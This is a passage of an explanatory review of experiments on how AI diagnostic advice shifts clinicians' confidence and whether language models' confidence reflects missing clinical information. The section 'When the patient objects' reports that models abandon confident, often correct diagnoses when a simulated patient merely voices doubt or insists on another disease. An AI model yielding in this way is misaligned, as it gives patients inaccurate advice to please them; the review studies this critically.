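In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how AI advice changed the confidence of 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 written cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then received advice from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model trained on text. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. About half the students also received an explanation of the advice. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct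 diagnosis.

| Student's first choice | AI advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When the AI agreed with a student's correct first choice, the student's confidence rose by about 11 points. Disagreement lowered confidence by much more, even when the student was right and the AI was wrong. On the ward, a fall from 80% to 36% would be a good reason to order another test. Khanna and colleagues suggest that false confidence makes doctors less likely to seek second opinions. However, students in their experiment could not request more information or a second opinion, so the effect on information gathering is unknown.

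Practising doctors were much more cautious in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), which reports an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read six written cases of a possible urinary infection and estimated its probability before and after seeing one more result. A randomly chosen group saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and the others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result. The researchers told the doctors that both sources had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the two results should have had the same effect on their estimates.

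The dipstick result changed doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI result by about 11. In the AI group, 34% of doctors hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Doctors who said they distrusted the tool, or couldn't see how it worked, were less likely to use it.

Doctors also gave too little weight to negative AI results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result should raise a 50% probability to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The doctors' average responses to the AI correspond to about 65% and 35%. They didn't underweight negative dipstick results. After a negative result, doctors in the AI group were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic.

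Huang and colleagues asked the doctors whether they would send the urine for a culture or other laboratory test, but the study's main findings are about estimates and prescriptions. The third of doctors who ignored the AI probably gathered about as much information as they would have without its advice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The Danish doctors then read three more cases, each with a dipstick result and an AI result that always agreed. Huang and colleagues told one group that the AI had already used the dipstick result and the other group that it had not. If the AI result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the dipstick result has a likelihood ratio of 2, two independent results should raise a doctor's estimate from 50% to 86%. If the AI has already used the dipstick result, the estimate should rise only to 75%.

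Doctors changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both groups, although a reminder of the overlap appeared on every screen. If they had updated correctly, the average change would have been 7.3 points smaller in the group with overlapping results. The data rule out a difference of more than about 3 points. Doctors with overlapping results were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw a positive AI result and a positive dipstick than when they saw the AI result alone, although the dipstick added no new information. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that agreement can raise confidence more than it should.

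Radiologists seem to make a similar mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They compared the estimates with the average opinion of five chest specialists, a sensible standard but not proof of what each patient had.

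The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. Leaving out a constant, their best-fitting model is

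log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.87 × log-odds without AI

Here, log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of disease, and the AI evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to the reader's own findings. Radiologists gave the AI evidence a weight much lower than 1. The model also fitted their behaviour best when the researchers assumed that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

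Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. Double counting can, because it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 50%. The AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence of disease, because it is three times the usual rate. But if it reflects the same shadow, it suggests that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, and the estimate should fall. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence raises the estimate instead.

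According to Agarwal and colleagues, treating the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own judgment as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments, and in those the AI made radiologists less accurate. The AI improved accuracy considerably in another 24.7% and slightly reduced it in the remaining 53.8%. Across all assessments, the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled.

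The AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that an abnormality was absent. Some of this pattern would probably appear without any AI, because the researchers grouped cases by the radiologist's estimate without AI, and people rarely give identical estimates twice. On a second reading, an estimate of 50% has much more room to improve than a confident, correct one. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for showing AI advice only to unsure doctors than it might seem.

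Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient and that AI advice increased this by about 4%, so it did not make them stop sooner overall. The radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, but a single answer covered both, so the effect on test orders alone is unknown.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

Doctors are more likely to accept AI advice when it comes with evidence, whether or not the advice is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) at the German Cancer Research Center tested an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answer (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they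 first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI system's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The counts imply that the system was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied all its answers.

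Chanda and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supportive citation was generally reasonable. On questions that three physicians had rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a passage about the right disease can look like support for a wrong answer. The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to find support.

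Chanda and colleagues did not collect confidence ratings, and they told the physicians not to use other resources, so the effect on information gathering is unknown. In practice, a physician torn between two answers might have looked up the question. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question a second time. When GPT-5 replaced the older model the physicians had used, the system answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. Doctors with a newer model would therefore see wrong advice less often, but they might become less alert to it.

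Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. The paper's abstract gives slightly smaller effects of 4.3 and 4.6 percentage points. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier radiology study in which heatmaps highlighting the parts of an image behind an AI's diagnosis led radiologists to accept both right and wrong diagnoses more quickly.

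The format of an explanation may matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as either a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The last two columns show how often the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's first suggestion when the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right, and when both were wrong.

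| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in points | AI's first diagnosis right | Match when the AI was right | Match when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think that this reasoning helps radiologists spot errors, while a list of five diagnoses can seem complete and discourage them from considering others. That would fit the Berlin trial described earlier, in which students were most overconfident when their list of diagnoses left out the right one.

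The matching figures are weaker evidence of blind trust than they look. The radiologists did not first answer without the AI, so those who would have made the same mistake unaided count as following it. The AI also made different errors in the three formats, and its step-by-step advice was right more often. The advantage of step-by-step advice remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. It was no longer significant when they used only cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases in which the format could matter. The researchers measured accuracy and agreement with the AI, and used decision time only to adjust their results, so the effects on confidence and information gathering are unknown.

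### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may never form an independent opinion, so their agreement with it would be weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors see the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The trial followed an earlier one in which physicians using an ordinary LLM did worse than the LLM alone.

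Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each written case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on any disagreements. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the doctor-first group wrote their answers using ordinary resources, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised or kept them. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

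Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% in the doctor-first group after seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% in the AI-first group. The 3-point difference between the AI groups could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Cases took an average of 631 seconds in the AI-first group and 688 in the doctor-first group. That difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

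Afterwards, 96% of physicians in the AI-first group and 97% in the doctor-first group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis. In the doctor-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and did not change in the rest. Confidence seems to have risen more widely than performance. Some of that confidence was justified, since 61 cases already had a perfect score before the physicians saw the AI's advice. The survey covered the whole session, so it can't show whether physicians also became more confident in the cases they got wrong.

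In the doctor-first group, the AI may have agreed with physicians partly because it had seen their answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues think that the AI's answers shifted towards the physician's. If so, a physician who took the agreement as independent confirmation would be overconfident for much the same reason as the Danish doctors, who counted the dipstick result twice.

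After the required steps, physicians could ask the AI more questions. In the doctor-first group, 14 of 43 asked none, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. This difference would be expected if physicians stopped looking for information once they and the AI agreed, but the groups are small, and physicians who have already worked through a case may have less to ask. The written cases supplied the history, examination and test results. Everett and colleagues write that information gathering was "assumed, not assessed", so the effect on what physicians ask patients or which tests they order is unknown.

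### When the AI shows how sure it is

An AI system can also display its own confidence, which could help a doctor decide when to check its advice if that confidence is a reliable guide to its errors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied how 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, responded to this information. The clinicians judged breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI system that was about 81% accurate. In the first of four rounds with AI, they saw only its diagnosis. In the other three, they also saw the probabilities it gave to the three possible diagnoses. The study classed the highest probability as high confidence if it was at least 90% and low confidence otherwise.

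The table compares images shown with a probability to images shown with only a diagnosis. Trust and agreement are on a 5-point scale.

| Outcome | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Time on the image | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |
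| Share of diagnoses right | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

When the AI's confidence was low, clinicians agreed with it less and took longer. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that low AI confidence leads doctors to seek more information, although they may have spent the extra time studying the same image. But the researchers did not vary the displayed confidence for the same image. The AI was probably less confident on harder images, which would take longer to read regardless of the confidence shown. The rounds also came in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results.

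Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the AI and slightly reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, because they report a fall of 1.5 points as statistically significant and a fall of 8.7 points in the same analysis as far from significant. The two p-values may have been switched, in which case accuracy fell on the low-confidence images and the evidence for overreliance disappears. The researchers also write in the abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the small rise in the table could be due to chance. The clinicians could not request further tests.

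Khanna and colleagues compared the two ways of presenting advice more directly by randomly assigning students to see either one recommended diagnosis or the AI's probabilities for several. The table shows the average probability that students then gave to the correct diagnosis.

| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
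| One diagnosis and an explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities and an explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Students were less persuaded by advice that gave probabilities than by advice that gave one diagnosis, so they did somewhat better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that adding an explanation reduced performance more alongside probabilities than alongside one diagnosis. Even so, students who saw probabilities still did better when the advice was wrong.

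The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also saw probabilities. They became more accurate when the AI's probability of an abnormality was close to zero and less accurate when it was middling. This result is firmer than the one for the radiologists' own confidence, because the AI's probability for an X-ray did not change between readings. A middling probability could usefully prompt radiologists to get more information, but those in this experiment could not ask for the clinical history, because the researchers decided who saw it.

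## Tests of whether an AI system's confidence reflects missing information

An intermediate AI probability could prompt a radiologist to find out more, but this helps only if the AI's confidence tends to fall when an important finding is missing. An AI system that questions patients needs the same property, or it may stop asking too soon. Researchers have tested this in LLMs, mostly with written cases and simulated patients, and the results depend heavily on how they measure confidence.

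### Three ways to read a model's confidence

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The simplest way to measure its confidence is to average those probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this method failing. A model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a reaction to certain drugs. The first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", had a low probability, but once the model had written it, the rest were nearly inevitable. The average was 0.754, which made the model appear fairly confident.

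Suppose the first piece of a disease name had a probability of 0.17 and the other four had 0.9 each. The average is 0.754, but the chance of the model writing the whole name is only 0.17 × 0.9⁴, or 11%. The product would have been a better warning here, though multiplying also makes any long name look doubtful. Both figures describe how likely the model is to write certain words, not how likely the patient is to have the disease.

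Another test is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The answers ought to vary when information is missing, but they may not. A patient who reports only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, yet a model that has learned to favour flu because it is common may answer "flu" almost every time.

The third way is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. These ratings can change even when the patient's information stays the same. Ren and colleagues took conversations between doctors and patients, reworded one or two exchanges, and added the reworded version to the end. Within a single case, the standard deviation of the ratings from Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, averaged 48% of their mean, compared with 24% for agreement between answers and 15% for average word probability. For a case with a mean rating of 60, that is a standard deviation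 of about 29 points, enough to change whether a system asks another question.

Ren and colleagues see a further problem with all three methods. Suppose a patient has stomach pain and a fever, and the model correctly diagnoses food poisoning. Appendicitis or a urinary infection could cause the same symptoms, so the model was right without enough information to rule them out. The researchers conclude that confidence should reflect how complete the information is as well as whether the diagnosis is right.

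A well-calibrated model's confidence would already largely reflect missing information, because the model would be only 40% sure of food poisoning if 40% of patients with those symptoms had it. But the probability alone can't show whether another question would help, as with the two doctors who gave the same probability of a heart attack.

### Twenty-seven methods, six amounts of information

To compare the methods, Ren and colleagues collected 583 cases from three datasets. DDXPlus contains computer-generated patients, whose records the researchers turned into conversations. MediTOD contains dialogues between doctors and patients. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, and the researchers removed the answer options. A model diagnosed each case six times, using 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. The 1% version was a single exchange or sentence.

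The researchers tested 27 methods on Llama-3.1. Ten used word probabilities, 13 used agreement between answers, and four asked the model in different ways. Only 11 could be used on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because the others need access to a model's internal calculations. Both models' accuracy rose roughly linearly as they received more information.

The main question was whether confidence rose with accuracy. Methods that used word probabilities were inconsistent. On Llama-3.1, one of them, perplexity, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.98 on the exam questions but 0.51 on DDXPlus. Asking the model to rate its confidence was more consistent, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 across both models and all three datasets.

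These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each seems to rest on only six points. Ren and colleagues don't give the number, but their p-values are consistent with six points, such as p = 0.059 for a correlation of 0.794. Each point would then be the average confidence and accuracy of all cases at one level of information.

A system's average confidence can correlate perfectly with its accuracy even if it ignores the patient and bases its confidence only on how much text it has received. Suppose its diagnoses are right 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time at the six levels of information, and it gives every patient at a given level the same confidence, rising in equal steps from 30% to 80%. The correlation is 1, but among patients at the same level, its confidence can't separate the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. It would ask everyone the same number of questions,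 including the patient whose first answer settled the diagnosis and the one whose crucial symptom hadn't come up.

The AUROC, which compares individual answers, is a better guide but can also mislead. If the researchers pooled all six levels to calculate it, the imaginary system would score 0.71, because its later diagnoses are both more confident and more often right. When they asked GPT-4.1 for a rating on the DDXPlus cases, the correlation was 0.989 but the AUROC was only 0.682. The rating therefore followed the amount of information closely on average but was only a weak sign of whether a particular diagnosis was right.

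### Checking for the symptoms that should be there

Ren and colleagues then built their own method, MedConf, which looks for gaps in the patient's story. The LLM first makes a diagnosis. A search program retrieves the 15 most relevant passages about that disease from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia. The LLM uses these passages to list the expected symptoms and labels each one by importance. It then marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, missing, or contradicted. Finally, it gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

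In the researchers' example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. The fever counts as supported, but several more decisive symptoms of appendicitis are missing, so the confidence score is 30. The LLM chooses this score by following instructions to weigh the supported, missing and contradicted symptoms by importance, without a formula. MedConf therefore still relies on asking the model how confident it is, but gives it a checklist to work from.

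The table compares MedConf with whichever other method had the highest AUROC in each setting.

| Model and cases | MedConf: AUROC | Best other method: AUROC | MedConf: correlation | Best other method: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.968 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.905 |
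| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.989 | 0.906 |

MedConf had the higher AUROC every time, which is good evidence that the checklist helps, but the improvement is modest, mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. The exception is GPT-4.1 on DDXPlus, where which method is better depends on the measure. The paper also gives two AUROCs for MedConf with Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus, 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.772 in a later one. This difference is about as large as MedConf's lead over asking for a rating in the same setting.

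The later comparison removed parts of MedConf one at a time. Removing the importance labels lowered the AUROC most, from 0.772 to 0.639, while removing the literature search lowered it to 0.670. If this holds up, counting missing symptoms isn't enough, and the system also needs to take into account which ones matter. The threshold model predicts this, since a finding is worth having only if it could change the decision. However, MedConf checks symptoms against one diagnosis at a time, so it could make the same mistake as the medical students who collected facts about one disease and ignored the alternative. For example, it would count a fever in favour of appendicitis even if fever were just as common in food poisoning.

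MedConf's scores also varied less within a case when the researchers added reworded exchanges, by 12% of their mean compared with 48% for the plain rating.

### Letting the score decide when to stop

Ren and colleagues also used four of the methods to decide when an AI agent should stop questioning a simulated patient and give a diagnosis. The agent stopped once its confidence passed a fixed threshold. They don't name the model behind the agent in their description of this test.

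| How the agent measured its confidence | Average utterances per consultation | Diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Rating from the model | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The agent that used word probabilities reached high confidence almost immediately, stopped after about five utterances and was wrong three times in four. This is premature closure, and in this case confidence certainly caused it, because the researchers had programmed the agent to stop when its confidence was high enough. MedConf was as accurate as the plain rating but needed about seven fewer utterances.

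That saving depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. A lower threshold for the plain rating would have shortened its consultations, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. To show that one method gives better information than another, the researchers would need to try a range of thresholds for each and compare accuracy in consultations of the same length. Even the best agents were wrong in 64% of consultations, so a score above the threshold gave little reassurance. The next section covers systems that use other rules for choosing questions and deciding when to stop.

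### Missing findings and conflicting ones

Ren and colleagues removed information by cutting cases short, which makes the whole case vaguer at once. Nazzal (2026) varied the evidence more deliberately in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. He wrote a program that generated 45 invented patients whose memory problems could come from Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The evidence favoured one diagnosis strongly, favoured one moderately, or was evenly balanced. It was also clear, incomplete or conflicting. An incomplete case might lack a relative's account or a memory test, while a conflicting one contained signs of both conditions.

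OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano judged each case three times, with slightly different instructions. Each time, it gave a diagnosis, rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and reported whether it needed more information. Excluding the evenly balanced cases, which had no right answer, left 108 trials. The model was correct in 93.5% of these, and the AUROC was 0.876.

The AUROC of 0.876 is much higher than those in the MedConf tests, but it depends on only seven wrong answers. All seven came from cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline, involving at most six patients. With so few errors, another set of invented patients could easily have given a much higher or lower figure.

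Missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 points on average, after allowing for the strength of the evidence, but conflicting information made almost no difference (−0.1 points, p = 0.94). This is worrying because a finding that doesn't fit is often the best reason to reconsider a diagnosis. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, yet its confidence averaged 73%.

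Even when information was missing, confidence fell only slightly. Naming the two diagnoses in the instructions instead of labelling them with letters lowered confidence by 3.2 points, two-thirds as much as leaving out clinical findings. On the evenly balanced cases, where either diagnosis should be right about half the time, confidence averaged 64% with information missing and about 70% otherwise.

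Asking the model directly whether it needed more information worked better in these cases. It answered yes in all 27 trials with evenly balanced evidence. It gave the answer that Nazzal had set as correct in all 45 trials with missing information, but in only a third of trials where the evidence was strong and conflicting. A system could therefore fail to search further because of how its designers ask about doubt, even if the model would have expressed that doubt in answer to a different question.

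Nazzal repeated the test with four other OpenAI models.

| Model | Diagnoses right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | Undefined |

gpt-5.5 answered every case correctly, so its AUROC, which compares confidence on right and wrong answers, can't be calculated. Its confidence averaged 79%, about 21 points too low, and a system that asked for more information whenever it was less than 80% sure would have asked many unnecessary questions. These cases are now too easy to show whether a strong model's confidence falls when it is about to make a mistake.

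### Surer as the case unfolds

In real diagnosis, the doctor or system has to request missing information, which arrives piece by piece. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test based on the oral examination, or viva, that medical students take. The model reads a short opening description, asks about the patient's history and examination, and gives a provisional diagnosis with its confidence. It can then order blood tests and scans before giving a final diagnosis, again with its confidence. The cases came from published case reports that physicians had reviewed.

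The table shows how often the first diagnosis on each model's list was exactly right and the model's average confidence in the diagnoses it gave. The last column shows the model's accuracy when it received the whole case at once.

| Model | Provisional: right | Provisional: confidence | Final: right | Final: confidence | Right with whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 45% | 35% | 77% | 69% |
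| o4-mini | 15% | 38% | 32% | 78% | 63% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% | 49% | 23% | 70% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 33% | 23% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 29% | 21% | 47% | 47% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10% | 30% | 16% | 36% | 60% |

Every model was far more accurate when given the whole case than when it had to gather the information itself, so its final confidence should have stayed low. But in five of the six models, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as they gathered more information, from 28 to 42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap also widened for Oskamp's judges as they read more of a life history, although their accuracy hardly improved and the models' did. The table counts only exact matches, so giving credit for near misses would narrow the gaps.

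Chiu and colleagues also found that when models kept a diagnosis from the provisional stage to the final one, they tended to become more confident in it whether or not it was right. They interpret this as a form of confirmation bias. The average rise was between 5 and 12 points for five models and zero for Grok 3 mini. Some rise is to be expected even without bias, because models are more likely to drop diagnoses they become less sure of, so those they keep are mainly the ones that gained support. This doesn't justify greater confidence in wrong diagnoses, but it makes the size of the rise a poor measure of the bias.

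The researchers used an LLM to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate tests. On this evidence, the models' main difficulty resembled that of a doctor in the HyGene model, who can't look for evidence about a disease that never came to mind. A confidence score for the diagnoses a model has already listed doesn't help it think of a missing one.

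### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses, has now been used with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. Each chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment while a physician watched. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses had become slow.

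The AI system AMIE keeps a running differential diagnosis and a list of gaps in its information. Before it presents any diagnoses, it goes through a stage meant to fill those gaps and raise its confidence. The physicians who watched its conversations never had to stop one, though one physician corrected a statement that described a patient's past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks later, three internists read the medical records and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had also attended their appointments. AMIE's first suggestion matched this diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. Other physicians, who didn't know which list came from AMIE, rated its differential diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients.

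AMIE produces written reasoning between its messages, and the researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the probability of each diagnosis from this reasoning after every turn. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final differential was right or wrong, so a doctor watching its confidence rise would have learned little about whether to trust it.

This is the only result here from real patients, but it is exploratory. If "right" meant that the list included the final diagnosis, there were only ten wrong cases to compare. Even with a similar fall, AMIE may have been less sure throughout in the cases it got wrong, which would still be a useful signal. Another model also inferred the probabilities from AMIE's reasoning.

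AMIE's confidence also rose when its diagnosis was wrong, which isn't surprising because it could only ask questions. For 46 of the 98 patients, a test such as a scan or a culture confirmed the final diagnosis, so even a thorough chat ended without the decisive information. AMIE's confidence may have risen with the number of gaps it filled, regardless of how important the remaining gap was.

The final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE either, because clinicians received its list before the appointment. For the other 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. In a survey after 44 appointments for which the clinician had read the material, 57% of responses indicated that it had definitely or probably changed what the clinician did. AMIE's influence could therefore explain some of its agreement with the final diagnoses, which would make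 its confidence look better justified than it was.

### When the patient objects

An AI system's confidence should fall when evidence is missing and stay the same when the evidence hasn't changed. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether it stays the same, using nine models and 1,391 cases from exam questions and case reports. Each model read the whole case, listed five diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. A simulated patient then replied three times without adding any medical information. In some conversations the patient only asked practical questions. In others the patient expressed vague doubt, such as "Are you sure?", or insisted on a different disease.

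The table shows how often models abandoned a leading diagnosis that they had initially rated 5 out of 5.

| Model | No objection | Vague doubt | Patient insists on another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 1.9% | 26.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.6% | 42.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.8% | 44.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 61.6% | 29.7% |
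| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.2% | 73.0% | 37.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.8% | 89.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 93.5% | 65.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are the newest commercial models in any of these tests, and the researchers describe them as the free versions behind the two most widely used chat assistants. When a patient expressed vague doubt, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned about two-fifths of its most confident diagnoses and GPT-5.6 Luna about three-fifths. Every model except MedGemma-27B abandoned its diagnosis more often after vague doubt than after being given a rival diagnosis. This may be because a model can check a named disease against the case and reject it, but a general feeling that something is wrong gives it nothing to check.

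A good doctor might also take a patient's doubt seriously, and would probably ask what didn't seem to fit. Changing the diagnosis without asking is harder to defend, though it isn't always harmful, because many of the models' first diagnoses were wrong. But when patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 60% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 43% to 31%. Manoranjan and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before answering, so the figures may differ for people who use those modes.

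The ratings carried little information because every model rated at least 95% of its leading diagnoses 4 or 5, including many that were wrong. Diagnoses rated 5 survived objections more often than lower-rated ones, but a system that asked for more information only when its rating fell below 4 would rarely do so.

For six of the models, the researchers could also calculate certainty from word probabilities, by comparing how likely the model was to write each of several candidate diagnoses after reading the case. On exam questions, ratings averaged 4.6 for the fifth of leading diagnoses that were least certain by this measure and 4.9 for the most certain fifth. The models abandoned 75% of the least certain diagnoses after a vague expression of doubt, compared with 46% of the most certain. The probabilities therefore distinguished diagnoses the models were more likely to abandon from firmer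 ones with nearly identical ratings.

This seems to contradict the MedConf tests, in which asking for a rating usually beat word probabilities, but the two teams used the probabilities differently. Averaging them across one diagnosis produces the high score for "Anticholinergic Toxicity", while comparing several diagnoses shows whether the model had a close second choice. The rating scales also differed, and a rating out of 100 gives more room to express doubt than one out of 5. Neither team tested whether comparing diagnoses would also reveal a missing finding, but Ren and colleagues' six levels of information could be used to test this.

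## Rules that decide when an AI system asks for more

In the MedConf test, an AI agent stopped questioning a simulated patient once its confidence passed a fixed level. This is the simplest rule such a system can follow, but it doesn't determine what to ask, and a system that follows it keeps asking even when no answer would help.

### What a question is worth

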